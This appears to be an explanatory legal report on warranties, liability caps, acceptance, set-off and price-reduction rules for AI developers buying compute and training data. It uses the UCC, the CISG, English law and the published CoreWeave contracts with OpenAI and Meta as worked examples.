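# Liability and warranty rules for suppliers of compute and training data to AI developers

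## What do AI developers buy, and what is a warranty?

AI developers rent or buy computing hardware, license text and images to train on, and pay outside firms to test or certify their systems. Warranty and liability rules determine who bears the loss when one of these goods or services turns out worse than the buyer expected. Some of these rules come from statutes and court decisions, and many come from contracts between buyer and supplier. They matter especially here because developers often cannot tell, even after months of use, whether they got what they paid for, and because the sums are large. CoreWeave (2025), which rents out computing capacity, put the total value of its contracts with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, at about $22.4 billion.

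### Compute, training data and safety credentials

"Compute" means computing capacity. Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. A developer can buy the chips and lease space and power for them in a data centre. It can also rent GPUs that another company owns and runs, which the legal guide on Mondaq calls "GPU as a service". If the service is "bare metal", the customer doesn't share the machines with anyone else. A third option is to buy inference, where the supplier runs a finished model and charges by the token (a fragment of text, often shorter than a word). A buyer of tokens never sees the machines and has to trust the supplier about which model is being used.

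The form of the purchase affects which law applies. TechInformed's *Microsoft signs $9.7 billion IREN deal for Nvidia GB300 capacity* reports that the data-centre company IREN agreed to buy GPUs and related equipment from Dell for $5.8 billion, and to give Microsoft access to GPU capacity in Texas for five years for about $9.7 billion. Dell is selling goods, while IREN is selling a service. If a chip fails in an arrangement like this, the company that bought it may have a claim under the law on sales of goods, while the company that rented it must rely mainly on its service contract.

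*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI supply chains, describes platforms that collect data from their own users and aggregators that assemble and label large datasets. Such suppliers may provide licensed collections, such as a publisher's archive, commissioned work, such as answers that people write for pay, or scraped material, which is copied from public web pages. A developer that scrapes the web itself has no seller, so nobody has promised it anything. If it buys a scraped collection from an aggregator, it has a seller to hold responsible, but that seller may never have dealt with the people who wrote the text and may base its promise about their rights on little more than its own legal opinion.

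A safety credential is an audit report, certificate or evaluation result offered as evidence that a system or supplier is safe. Developers ask their suppliers for these credentials. For example, CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, requires CoreWeave to keep security standards at least as strict as those issued by a recognised standards organisation for comparable cloud services. Its examples are SOC 2, a type of auditor's report on a service company's controls, and ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. Developers also pay for tests of their own models and show the results to customers.

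Suppliers advertise performance credentials in much the same way. IREN (2026) announced that it had earned "Exemplar Cloud" status after NVIDIA tested one of its installations. NVIDIA also designs the GPUs in that installation, so a customer might want to know more about the test before paying extra for the status.

### The contract vocabulary

A warranty is a seller's promise that what it supplies has a stated quality. In the OpenAI agreement, CoreWeave warrants that its services will perform in accordance with the documentation and the order form. In its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, CoreWeave warrants that the services will perform "materially" in accordance with the documentation. A small shortfall could therefore breach the OpenAI warranty but not the Meta warranty.

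The law can also imply warranties that the contract doesn't state, such as a warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary use. Sellers commonly exclude these, and CoreWeave does so in both agreements.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified events, usually claims by outsiders. If a third party sues Meta, alleging that CoreWeave's service infringes its intellectual property, CoreWeave must defend the case and pay the damages. The indemnity does not cover Meta's losses from slow service.

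The OpenAI agreement shows how a warranty and an indemnity can divide the same risk. CoreWeave warrants only that, to its knowledge, the service infringes nobody's rights, but its indemnity for infringement claims has no such limit. CoreWeave therefore avoids vouching for a fact it cannot fully check, while still agreeing to pay if that fact turns out to be false. The same arrangement would clearly suit training data, where neither side may know who owns every page.

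Acceptance is the buyer's confirmation that a supply meets the contract. According to the newsletter article *GPU Cluster Acceptance, Explained* (Sean, 2026), a customer renting GPUs usually tests a rack against the contract, signs off on it, and then starts paying the monthly fee. Silence during the short test window can count as acceptance. In August 2026, IREN announced that Microsoft had accepted the first of four 50-megawatt deployments in Texas.

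A service credit is an agreed reduction in fees when a service misses a stated level. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) are its public terms for customers without a negotiated deal. They give a customer who suffers too much downtime ten days to request a credit, and the customer must send log files that show the errors. Credits cannot exceed half of that month's bill, and the customer can spend them only on more CoreWeave services. The customer has no other remedy for missed uptime.

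A liability cap is a contractual maximum on the damages one party can owe. The same public terms set it at the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a customer has paid $2 million over the year and a fault by CoreWeave causes it $5 million of direct loss, the customer can recover at most $2 million. The terms separately exclude knock-on losses, such as sales the customer missed because a product came out late. OpenAI and Meta negotiated their own caps, but CoreWeave blacked out the figures in the copies of the contracts it filed with the US securities regulator.

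### What a buyer can check, and when

All of these terms work best when somebody can establish what the seller delivered. Economists classify goods by how easily a buyer can do that. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, describe a classification that goes back to the economist Phillip Nelson in 1970. Clothes are a "search good" because buyers can inspect them before paying. Wine is an "experience good" because its quality becomes clear only when somebody drinks it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the "credence good", whose quality the buyer may not learn even afterwards. Darby and Karni's typical example was repair work, according to *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006). A driver whose car runs again does not know whether it needed the new part.

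Five claims that matter to AI developers fall at different points on this scale.

| Claim | When the buyer can check it | What the check consists of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of GPUs | Before payment starts, for a dedicated cluster | Counting and testing at acceptance |
| Uptime | Only in use | Comparing logs with the promised level |
| Copyright clearance | In part before purchase, in part years later | Reading licences; waiting to see who sues |
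| Absence of machine-written data | Hardly at all | Sampling, or watching the work being done |
| Safety | Hardly at all | Tests that can find faults but cannot rule them out |

Uptime is the easiest of the five to put a monetary value on, since it is a single number. CoreWeave sets a public monthly uptime objective of 99.9% for customers who spread their work over several regions and 99% for those in one region. In a 30-day month, that allows about 43 minutes of downtime in the first case and a little over seven hours in the second.

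The supplier may do the measuring instead of the buyer. NVIDIA (2025) promises customers of its DGX Cloud service 95% "capacity availability", meaning that it will deliver at least 95% of the system-hours it committed. A customer with ten systems for 30 days has 7,200 committed hours, so NVIDIA can fall 360 hours short and still meet the target. NVIDIA calculates the figure from its own monitoring and customers' reports, and ignores gaps of less than an hour.

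Years without a copyright lawsuit do not show that a seller had the rights it claimed, although a successful lawsuit can show that it lacked them. Hopkins and colleagues note that ownership and licensing are increasingly disputed, especially for material created by platform users.

Machine-written text is harder still. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a model's output can't be traced to a particular source, and that watermarking (hiding a detectable pattern in the output) has not solved the problem. A developer that commissions human work can also supervise the people who write it, which is impossible with an existing archive.

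On safety, Ammann and Dalrymple argue in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that nobody can make verifiable claims about how they trained a model, or what safeguards they built in, without giving full access to the model. Even after an honest evaluation, the customer cannot be confident that the evaluator tested the same model the customer is using, or that the developer has not changed it since. They compare this to the used-car market before the odometer, when sellers could not prove how far a car had travelled. They are arguing for a research programme to build a means of verification into AI chips, so they have reason to stress how little exists today. The comparison also understates the problem a little, because mileage is a single number and nobody has agreed on one for safety.

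Economic theory gives some reason to worry about goods like these. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, model a competitive market in which customers lack the expertise to judge a service before or after they buy it, and find that no equilibrium is free of fraud. AI developers are far more expert than these customers, but their expertise is of limited use when evidence is missing, such as when nobody recorded who wrote a text.

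### Non-conforming and unverified supply

A supply is non-conforming if it fails to match what the contract or the law requires, and unverified if nobody has shown whether it matches. The law gives a buyer remedies for non-conforming supply, but generally not for supply that is only unverified.

A developer might pay for 200,000 recorded conversations and receive all of them in working files, but without a provenance file, which records where the conversations came from, who held rights in them and how they were changed. If the contract promised that file, its absence is a breach. The developer does not need to prove that anything is wrong with the conversations themselves, because the file was part of what it bought.

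If the contract described the collection only as "200,000 conversations in English", the seller has delivered what it promised, whether or not the speakers consented. The developer remains uncertain whether they did. Unless the law implies a further promise, or the seller misled the developer about the source, the developer has no promise about consent to enforce. Its only leverage may have been in negotiating the price before signing.

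A dataset can breach a warranty without the developer being able to prove it. Suppose the seller warrants that humans wrote every line, but a chatbot wrote a third of them. The data is non-conforming from the day it arrives, but the party alleging a breach normally has to prove it, and it may be impossible to tell whether a dataset contains machine-written text. A promise of evidence can therefore be worth more to the developer than a promise of quality. If the seller promises a signed log of who wrote what, the developer can easily check whether it was delivered. The log may be false, but it still gives the developer a definite statement to test and to sue on.

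### Four things a buyer can do

A buyer can bid less for supply it cannot verify. This is the only response that is always available, because the buyer makes it before there is a contract and needs no breach or proof. Suppose a dataset is worth $1 million to a developer if its rights are clean and nothing if they are not, and the developer sees a 20% chance that they are not. The developer should pay at most $800,000, or $700,000 if bad data would also cost it $500,000 in retraining. This discount differs from a price reduction in the legal sense, which is a remedy after delivery for goods worth less than the seller promised.

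The buyer can withhold all or part of its payment while a complaint is unresolved, or deduct money the supplier owes it (set-off). This is quick and needs no court, but it is risky because a buyer that withholds payment without a legal right to do so is in breach of contract. Contracts often remove the option. CoreWeave's agreements with OpenAI and Meta both bar the customer from withholding or offsetting amounts due.

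The buyer can reject a defective supply and refuse to pay for it if the defect meets the legal test for rejection and the buyer has not already accepted the supply. Rejection works well for faulty chips. It works badly for a month of computing, because the buyer cannot return hours it has used. It works even worse for training data, because a model may already have learned from the copy that the buyer deletes.

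Finally, the buyer can pay in full and then sue for damages. This keeps it out of default, but it faces legal costs and delay, it must prove its claim, and the liability cap limits what it can recover. The contract may narrow the claim further. For example, Meta's only remedies for a breach of CoreWeave's performance warranty are to end the agreement and recover prepaid fees for the remaining period.

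Buyers can also reward suppliers for providing proof instead of penalising them for lacking it. "Audit credit" has no settled legal meaning, but here it means any benefit that a supplier earns by passing an audit, such as a higher price, lighter inspection on delivery or a defence if somebody later sues. An audit credit differs from a service credit, which compensates the customer. For example, a data seller with an independent audit of its licences might receive the whole price on delivery, while a seller without one waits six months for the last fifth.

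## When may a buyer refuse, reduce or withhold payment?

After signing a contract, a buyer needs a legal right to refuse, reduce or withhold payment. Its rights depend on whether it bought goods, leased them or paid for a service. In the United States, Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) covers sales of goods. The UCC is a model statute that states enact with small changes, mostly under the same section numbers, and judges often rely on its official comments. Common law, which judges develop case by case, covers services. Much of what AI developers buy is probably a service, but the rules for goods are more detailed and generally more favorable to the buyer, so this section starts with them.

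### Buying goods

Suppose a developer agrees to buy 200 GPU servers for $80 million. Under section 2-313, the seller gives an express warranty when a statement of fact, a description or a sample becomes part of the basis of the bargain, even if the seller never uses the word "warranty". A data sheet that lists each server's memory can therefore bind the seller, but a claim that the servers are "world-class" is sales talk and creates no warranty.

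The law adds two implied warranties. Under section 2-314, a merchant warrants that its goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. Under section 2-315, a seller warrants that the goods are fit for the buyer's particular purpose, but only if the seller has reason to know that purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill to choose suitable goods. Compute Law Blog's *Warranty and construction defect claims for AI data centers* gives the example of a vendor that selects a cooling system for a known heat load. A developer that picks its own GPU model would struggle to bring a claim under section 2-315, because it relied on its own judgement.

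Section 2-316 lets sellers exclude both implied warranties. A clause that excludes the section 2-314 warranty by name must mention "merchantability" and, if written, must be conspicuous. In New York, under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the uniform commercial code* (2025), a term is conspicuous if a reasonable person ought to have noticed it in all the circumstances. Plain words such as "as is" can also exclude the implied warranties. Express warranties are harder to exclude. For example, a seller who describes a server as having eight GPUs can't disclaim that number in the small print.

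Section 2-513 normally lets the buyer inspect the servers on arrival, before paying. The buyer pays for the inspection but can recover the cost if the servers don't conform and the buyer rejects them. The parties can agree to limit the right to inspect but usually can't remove it altogether, according to the official comment in the D.C. Code. They can also agree that the buyer pays before inspecting. LegalFix's *Payment by buyer before inspection* (2019) explains that a defect then generally doesn't excuse the buyer from paying unless it is apparent without inspection. Paying on these terms doesn't count as accepting the servers, so the buyer keeps its right to reject them and claim its money back.

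The buyer's right to reject goods looks very strong as written. Section 2-601, in the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Commercial Code (Excerpt)*, lets a buyer reject a whole delivery if the goods fail "in any respect" to conform to the contract. If ten of the 200 servers have less memory than the seller promised, the developer can return all 200 or only the ten.

Other sections weaken this right. The buyer must reject within a reasonable time and notify the seller. It should also name the defects it has found, because the official comment on section 2-605 in the D.C. Code protects a seller misled by the buyer's silence about a problem the seller could have fixed. Section 2-508 lets the seller replace the ten servers if the delivery date has not passed. The seller may get extra time after that date if it had good reason to think the buyer would accept the original delivery.

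Delivery in instalments further weakens the right to refuse. If the servers arrive in four shipments, section 2-612 lets the developer refuse a shipment for a defect in the servers only if the defect substantially reduces that shipment's value and the seller can't cure it. The developer can also refuse a shipment for a defect in the required documents, so a missing test certificate might be enough if the contract requires one. The developer can treat the whole contract as broken only if the defects substantially reduce the value of the whole.

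### What changes after acceptance

Under section 2-606, a buyer accepts goods if, after a reasonable chance to inspect them, it tells the seller that they conform or that it will keep them anyway. It also accepts them if it fails to reject them in time or does something inconsistent with the seller's ownership, which could include putting the servers into production.

Acceptance affects who bears the burden of proof. Section 2-607 (Hawaii Revised Statutes, *Effect of acceptance; notice of breach; burden of establishing breach after acceptance*) requires a buyer to pay the contract price for accepted goods and to prove any breach it alleges. Courts generally infer that if the buyer rejected the goods in time, the seller must prove that they conformed. In *Miron v. Yonkers Raceway*, a 1968 federal appeal, the buyer of a racehorse found a broken bone in its leg the day after the auction and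 tried to return the horse. The court held that he had already accepted it, because buyers customarily had horses examined at the sale and he had not. He therefore had to prove that the leg was already broken when he bought the horse, and he could not.

The buyer also loses every remedy unless it notifies the seller within a reasonable time after it discovers, or should have discovered, the breach. In the notice, the buyer only needs to state that it claims a breach, according to the official comment in Hawaii Revised Statutes. A developer with an unexplained fall in training speed should therefore write to the seller before it finishes diagnosing the cause.

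Section 2-608 lets a buyer revoke its acceptance and return the goods if a defect substantially reduces their value to the buyer, and the buyer accepted them either because the defect was hard to discover beforehand or because of the seller's assurances. The buyer must revoke before the goods change substantially for any reason other than their own defects.

Most buyers that have installed the servers will want to keep them and pay less. Suppose GPU prices have risen since the developer signed, and the servers would have been worth $100 million if they had matched the contract but are worth only $60 million because of a fault. Under section 2-714 (*Buyer's damages for breach in regard to accepted goods*, Hawaii Revised Statutes), the usual measure of damages is $40 million, the difference between those two values at the time and place of acceptance, regardless of the contract price.

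Section 2-717, set out in the D.C. Code's *Deduction of damages from the price*, lets the developer deduct those damages from whatever it still owes under the same contract, provided it notifies the seller that it intends to do so. If the developer hasn't paid anything yet, it can deduct $40 million from the $80 million price and pay the remaining $40 million. It does this at its own risk, because if a court later finds that the fault reduced the value by only $10 million, the developer will have underpaid by $30 million.

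Sellers can limit all of these remedies by contract under section 2-719, for example by offering only repair or replacement. But the contract must still leave the buyer "a fair quantum of remedy", according to the official comment quoted by Lumen Learning, an online textbook publisher. If the seller promises only to replace faulty servers and then has no working ones to send, the buyer regains the ordinary remedies. Sellers can usually also exclude liability for knock-on losses, because courts seldom find such exclusions unfair between companies.

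### Suspending payment because of doubt

In *Is a Promise Plus a Right to Win a Lawsuit Enough*, the law firm Weil describes the dilemma of a buyer that only suspects the seller will breach. The buyer may lose money if it keeps performing and the seller then breaks the contract. But if it withholds performance and a court later disagrees with its suspicions, the buyer itself is in breach.

Section 2-609 comes closer than any other American rule to a right to suspend payment over doubts about the other side's performance. A party with "reasonable grounds for insecurity" can demand in writing adequate assurance that the other side will perform. While it waits, it can suspend its own performance if that is commercially reasonable. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-609*, a party that receives a justified demand repudiates the contract if it doesn't give adequate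 assurance within a reasonable time of no more than 30 days. If the supplier repudiates, the buyer can cancel and claim damages.

The right to suspend covers only performance for which the buyer has not already received the agreed return. A developer worried about the third shipment can hold back a prepayment for it, but can't use section 2-609 to avoid paying for the first two.

The official comment in the D.C. Code gives examples of reasonable grounds. A buyer that needs precision parts for immediate use may have such grounds if it discovers that the seller is sending defective parts to other customers with similar needs. A report from an apparently trustworthy source that the seller has shipped defective goods would normally be enough too. A developer could therefore probably make a demand after a credible report that its supplier had shipped faulty GPUs to another customer, even if its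 own servers had passed every test.

The grounds can even turn out to be false. The comment discusses *Corn Products Refining Co. v. Fasola*, a 1920 New Jersey case in which a seller of oils heard untrue rumours that a buyer was in financial trouble, and the buyer had stopped making the early payments that usually earned it a 2% discount. The drafters thought these facts justified a demand for security, but that a favourable report from the buyer's bank would have been adequate assurance if the buyer hadn't changed its payment habits.

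Whether an assurance is adequate depends on the seller's reputation and the seriousness of the defect. According to the same comment, a reputable seller's promise to look into a minor defect is normally enough, but a "known corner-cutter" may have to post a guarantee. If the defect prevents easy use of the goods, the seller must offer a remedy such as repair, replacement or money.

Section 2-609 is much less useful for doubts that existed from the start. The comment addresses a decline in a party's willingness or ability to perform "between the time of contracting and the time for performance". Under the same comment, a buyer that agreed to pay before inspection can't use a demand for assurance to escape the risk it took. By the same reasoning, a developer that bought data without asking for a provenance file would have trouble arguing a month later that the missing file made it insecure.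 The developer would need a new fact, such as a former employee's statement that the seller had invented the consent forms.

A seller can legally ignore an unjustified demand. The law firm Sills Cummis (2010) still advises sellers to answer within 30 days, because a court may later find that the demand was justified. A buyer whose legal right to evidence is uncertain can therefore still get it by asking, which is far less risky than suspending payment.

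*Adequate Assurance of Performance* (1998) reports that the most thorough survey of scholarly commentary on section 2-609 found little but praise. A buyer may still be unsure whether a court will accept its grounds for demanding assurance, but the contract can reduce that uncertainty. According to the official comment in the D.C. Code, the parties may define adequate assurance in any commercially reasonable way. For example, they could agree that the seller must run a benchmark in front of the buyer's engineers within ten days of a specified warning sign.

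### Paying for services

Under common law, a customer can stop paying altogether only if the supplier's breach is material, and cannot reject performance merely because it fails "in any respect". Whether a breach is material depends mainly on how much of the expected benefit the customer has lost, whether money can compensate for that loss, and whether the supplier is likely to fix the problem. If the supplier has substantially performed, the customer owes the price minus damages for whatever is missing.

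The classic New York case is *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921). A contract for a country house specified Reading brand pipe, and the builder accidentally installed other brands of the same quality. The owner refused to make the final payment of about $3,500. The court ordered him to pay because the builder had substantially performed and the substitution barely affected the house's value. A developer that rents one type of GPU and receives an equally fast substitute could also have to pay, unless its contract makes the exact model a condition of payment.

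Section 2-609 doesn't apply to services, but New York has a similar common-law rule for some of them. In *Norcon Power Partners v. Niagara Mohawk* (1998), a utility had agreed to buy electricity for 25 years and came to doubt that the power company would repay the large credits expected under the contract. New York's highest court held that a party to a long-term commercial contract between companies could demand adequate assurance if the contract was too complex for the companies to have foreseen and negotiated every protection. A five-year contract for computing capacity resembles that deal, but the supplier could reply that experienced lawyers on both sides considered the risk and chose the protections they wanted.

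New York judges had accepted something like this earlier. According to LexPlug's *Schenectady Steel Co. v. Bruno Trimpoli General Construction Co*, a majority upheld a customer's cancellation of a construction contract after the supplier replied only vaguely to its request for a schedule. One judge disagreed because the customer had meanwhile let the work continue. A customer that asks for assurance but then carries on as normal may weaken its case.

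### Are compute and data goods, services or licences?

Article 2 of the UCC defines goods as movable things, according to Florida Construction Legal Updates' *Hybrid Contracts for the Sale of Goods and Services*. GPU servers are plainly goods when a developer buys them. If the developer rents them and takes possession, it has a lease of goods, which Article 2A covers. But a cloud customer normally gets neither ownership nor possession. It sends instructions to machines that the supplier keeps, powers and repairs, so a court would probably treat the contract as a service contract. The argument for a lease is stronger for "bare metal" rental, but the supplier still holds the machines. Inference bought by the token is clearly a service.

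Training data is harder to classify as goods or services. A developer usually gets a licence to copy and use the material, and often downloads the files. Courts have frequently treated standard software as goods, especially when it comes on a disk or inside a machine, but they have disagreed about downloads, and there is little authority on training datasets. Williams (2018), in *Not So Good*, argues that software-dependent products such as internet-connected refrigerators have blurred the line between goods and services. If a court classed a dataset as goods, the buyer would gain the implied warranties and the right to reject for any defect. A careful buyer will write the promises it needs into the licence rather than rely on that outcome.

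Many purchases combine several of these elements. New York courts traditionally decided which element predominated and applied one body of law to the whole contract. In *Milau Associates v. North Avenue Development* (1977), a pipe in a newly installed sprinkler system burst and damaged textiles in a warehouse. The installation was mainly a service, so the textiles' owners couldn't rely on the UCC's implied warranties for the pipe. A New York judge later cited the case in *Fallsview Glatt Kosher Caterers, Inc. v. Rosenfeld*.

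Amendments to the UCC in 2022 changed this approach for a "hybrid transaction", which combines a sale of goods with services, a lease of other goods, or a sale, lease or licence of other property. If the goods predominate, Article 2 applies to the transaction, although other law can still apply to the parts that aren't about goods. If they don't, the Article 2 provisions that relate mainly to the goods still apply to them. *Massachusetts Proposes Adoption of 2022 UCC Amendments for Hybrid Transactions*, by the law firm Barclay Damon, gives the example of an air-conditioning system. If the contract was mostly for labour, the UCC warranties previously did not cover the equipment, but now they do.

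Suppose a developer pays $10 million for a package, with $3 million going to buy servers and $7 million to have the seller operate them for five years. Common law would probably have covered the whole package under the old test. It still covers the operation under the new test, but the seller now warrants that the servers are merchantable unless it has disclaimed that warranty.

New York's governor signed the amendments on 5 December 2025, and they took effect on 3 June 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New York Emerging Technologies Amendments to the New York Uniform Commercial Code* (2026). Martinez (2025), in *Equipment Finance News*, counts New York as the 33rd jurisdiction to adopt them, after others including California and Florida. The amendments may not apply to older deals. Morgan Lewis' *New York Enacts 2022 UCC Amendments Creating New Regime for Digital Assets* (2025) notes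 that the transition rules protect the expectations of parties to earlier transactions.

The predominant element will not always be obvious. ELFA's *Predominant Purpose*, from an equipment finance trade association, cites the official comments on leases, which list the agreement's language and the allocation of the price as factors but treat neither as decisive. Herrick's *New York UCC Amendments Now in Effect* adds that New York did not adopt the official comments to the amendments, so its judges are free to weigh the factors differently.

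The amendments do little for customers that rent all their compute remotely. A transaction is hybrid only if it includes a sale or lease of goods, and ordinary cloud rental and downloads under a data licence probably include neither. If training data arrives on hard drives, the UCC warranties may cover the drives, but the buyer is usually concerned about the data.

### Leases that require payment despite defects

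A developer that wants its own servers but can't afford to buy them may use a finance lease. The developer chooses the servers, and a leasing company buys them from the supplier and rents them to the developer. Under section 2A-407, once a business accepts the servers, its promise to pay becomes irrevocable and doesn't depend on anyone else's performance, so it still owes rent if the servers fail in the second month.

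The law puts the risk on the developer because the leasing company provides only money. It didn't choose or make the servers and usually knows nothing about them. The developer can still sue the supplier, since section 2A-209 passes the supplier's promises on to the developer. According to the official comment in LegalFix's *Section 28:2A-516*, the developer takes those promises subject to any defence the supplier has. A cap on liability that the leasing company accepted when it bought the servers could therefore limit the developer's claim too.

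The 2022 amendments cover leases that include services. Under the New York State Senate's bill, if the lease of goods does not predominate, section 2A-407 applies only to payments for possession and use of the goods. If a developer's $1 million monthly payment includes $400,000 for servers and $600,000 for running them, the statute makes only the obligation to pay the $400,000 irrevocable. Ordinary contract law determines whether the developer can withhold the rest. Developers that use finance leases need to test the servers before signing the acceptance certificate, because they can't withhold the rent as leverage afterwards.

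### Price reduction under the UN convention

If the buyer and seller are in different countries, the UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods may replace the UCC. It applies to most sales between businesses in two member countries unless the contract excludes it, as many do. The United States and China are members, but the United Kingdom is not. The convention doesn't cover contracts in which labour or services make up most of the supplier's obligations, so it can apply to imported servers but rarely to cloud rental.

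Article 35 requires goods to match the contract in quantity, quality and description and to be fit for their ordinary purpose. Under Article 39, the buyer must describe any defect to the seller within a reasonable time, and normally within two years of receiving the goods. The buyer can cancel only for a serious ("fundamental") breach or after certain failures to deliver. If ten of 200 servers are slightly below specification, the buyer can't return all 200, but it can reduce the price under Article 50 without the seller's agreement.

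Under Article 50, the buyer pays the contract price multiplied by the value of what it received and divided by the value of what the seller promised, both measured at delivery. For the servers in the example, that is $80 million × 60/100, or $48 million. An American buyer that deducted its damages would pay $40 million, because it keeps the whole benefit of having bought below value, while Article 50 reduces that benefit in proportion to the defect. A buyer that agreed to pay more than the promised goods were worth would pay less under Article 50 than by deducting damages.

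| Price agreed | Paid after deducting US damages | Paid under Article 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $80 million | $40 million | $48 million |
| $100 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| $120 million | $80 million | $72 million |

In every row, the goods are worth $60 million instead of the promised $100 million. Under the convention, a buyer with a good bargain can also claim damages, which should bring it close to the American result. Article 50 is most valuable to a buyer that overpaid, or whose seller has an excuse that blocks damages but not price reduction.

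Article 71 resembles section 2-609. A party may suspend performance if it becomes apparent after signing that the other will not perform a substantial part of its obligations, because of its conduct or a serious weakness in its creditworthiness or ability to perform. The suspending party must notify the other immediately and resume performance if the other provides adequate assurance. "Becomes apparent" is a demanding standard, and a buyer's inability to check the goods is not enough to meet it.

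### Set-off in English law

Under section 53 of the Sale of Goods Act 1979, an English buyer can use the seller's breach of warranty to reduce or eliminate the price. The usual measure is again the difference in value, so the buyer in the example would pay 40. English courts also allow set-off, for services as well as goods, if the customer's claim is so closely connected to the bill that it would be clearly unjust to enforce one without the other. The customer must estimate its claim reasonably and in good faith.

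English law gives customers no general right to demand adequate assurance that a supplier will perform. A customer with doubts must decide whether the supplier has already shown that it will not perform, and a customer that cancels wrongly on that basis is itself in breach.

Contracts can exclude set-off if the words are clear enough, as the House of Lords held in *Gilbert-Ash v. Modern Engineering* (1973). If the clause is in the supplier's standard terms, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 may require it to be reasonable. In *Stewart Gill v. Horatio Myer* (1992), a customer withheld the last 10% of the price of a conveyor system, and the Court of Appeal refused to enforce a clause that banned set-off. The clause was so broad that it would have stopped the customer from deducting even credits the supplier admitted it owed. The Act doesn't protect foreign companies whose contracts fall under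 English law only because the parties chose it, so many international compute customers can't use it to challenge a ban on set-off.

### Why doubt alone doesn't lower the price

Both price formulas use the value of what the seller promised and the value of what it delivered, and they apply only if there was a breach. A developer that can't tell whether the servers are faulty can't establish the delivered value or the breach.

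Suppose the developer thinks there is a 25% chance the servers are worth $60 million and a 75% chance they are worth the full $100 million. Their expected value is $90 million, but no rule described above lets the developer hold back the $10 million difference. It owes the full $80 million if the servers conform, and $40 million in the United States or $48 million under Article 50 if they don't. The 25% chance is relevant to how much the developer should have bid, and perhaps to whether it has grounds to demand assurance.

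A buyer who suspects a problem can try to prove it. If a dispute arises over goods, section 2-515 gives either side the right to inspect, test and sample them, even if the other side holds them. Under the New York State Senate's *Preserving Evidence of Goods in Dispute*, the parties can also agree to be bound by a third party's findings. Testing may reveal a faulty GPU, but probably not whether a person in a dataset gave consent five years ago.

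The calculation changes if the seller also promised an independent test report for every server but never provided any. Suppose the servers would sell for $100 million with the reports and $85 million without them. The American buyer deducts the $15 million difference as damages from the $80 million price and pays $65 million. Under Article 50, the buyer pays $80 million × 85/100, or $68 million. The buyer still needs evidence of the $15 million gap, which may be hard to find if few people trade servers or data without reports.

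Under a contract for goods, a buyer could reject the servers before acceptance if a required report is missing, although the seller might cure the breach by producing it. Under a service contract, a judge might treat a missing report as a minor breach and order the customer to pay almost the full price. A customer that wants to withhold payment until it receives the report should therefore make delivery of the report an express condition of payment.

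## What do actual compute contracts allow the buyer to do?

Published compute contracts give customers much more power before the monthly fee begins than afterwards. Once a fee is due, the customer generally must pay it and pursue any complaint separately. CoreWeave's 2025 agreement with OpenAI is an example. CoreWeave's older agreement with Meta shows how much terms can differ between customers of the same supplier.

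### OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave

The agreement covers bare-metal computing and contains only the general terms. Separate order forms specify the machines and prices, and override the main text if the two conflict. The order forms are confidential, so OpenAI may have rights that outsiders can't see, such as a right to test machines before paying. New York law governs the agreement.

CoreWeave promises in clause 7(b) that the service will perform according to the documentation and the order form. Clause 2(b) lets it replace hardware with an equivalent only if the change doesn't delay delivery, reduce performance or alter a technical specification. CoreWeave needs OpenAI's written consent to change a specification. If the order form listed the GPU model as a specification, CoreWeave would be in a weaker position after swapping models than the builder in *Jacob & Youngs*, who got paid despite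 installing the wrong brand of pipe.

Clause 7(c) excludes almost every other warranty, including the implied ones. If the GPUs reached every speed in the order form but ran OpenAI's newest model badly because of how that model moves data between chips, OpenAI would probably have no warranty claim. CoreWeave promised the listed speeds, not that a particular model would run well.

If CoreWeave breaches a warranty, clause 8(a) caps its liability at a sum that CoreWeave blacked out in the public copy. Security failures have a separate cap, which is also blacked out. Liability for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and breaches of confidentiality has no cap. Clause 8(b) excludes lost revenue and indirect losses in most cases. None of these limits reduces the fees that OpenAI owes.

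Under clause 11(a), amounts OpenAI owes may not be "withheld or offset by Customer against amounts due to Customer", which limits OpenAI's ability to use its payments as leverage. But CoreWeave can't suspend the service over unpaid fees that OpenAI is disputing in good faith, and it can't charge interest on disputed fees.

These rules are consistent if disputing whether a fee is due is different from making a separate claim against CoreWeave. Suppose CoreWeave bills OpenAI for 10,000 GPUs but has supplied only 9,000. OpenAI can argue that the fee for the missing 1,000 was never due, and CoreWeave can't cut off the service while they argue in good faith. If CoreWeave supplied all 10,000 but a network fault last month cost OpenAI $3 million, OpenAI can't deduct the $3 million from this month's bill and has to claim it separately.

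OpenAI could argue that the phrase "against amounts due to Customer" limits the whole ban, so it can still withhold a fee for a service it never received. CoreWeave could reply that the ban applies "for any reason", which suggests the parties wanted OpenAI to pay first and dispute the fee later. Even if CoreWeave is right, it cannot shut off the machines over the unpaid fee while OpenAI disputes it in good faith, a valuable protection for a developer in the middle of a training run.

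OpenAI doesn't have to pay during some interruptions. Under clause 2(d), fees stop while CoreWeave suspends the service for agreed maintenance. They also stop if a court or regulator forces the suspension, unless OpenAI's breach was the sole cause. Under clause 13(c), fees stop during events outside CoreWeave's control, such as a power cut that it couldn't reasonably work around. If OpenAI pays $90 million a month, a ten-day power cut of this kind reduces its bill by about $30 million. After 30 consecutive days, OpenAI can end the affected order and recover its unused prepayments.

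Neither clause covers machines that run badly. OpenAI therefore has a clearer right to stop paying when a storm cuts the power than when CoreWeave's own mistake halves the speed of the network. If the network is slow, OpenAI has to rely on the service levels, which CoreWeave left out of the public copy, or on a claim for breach of warranty.

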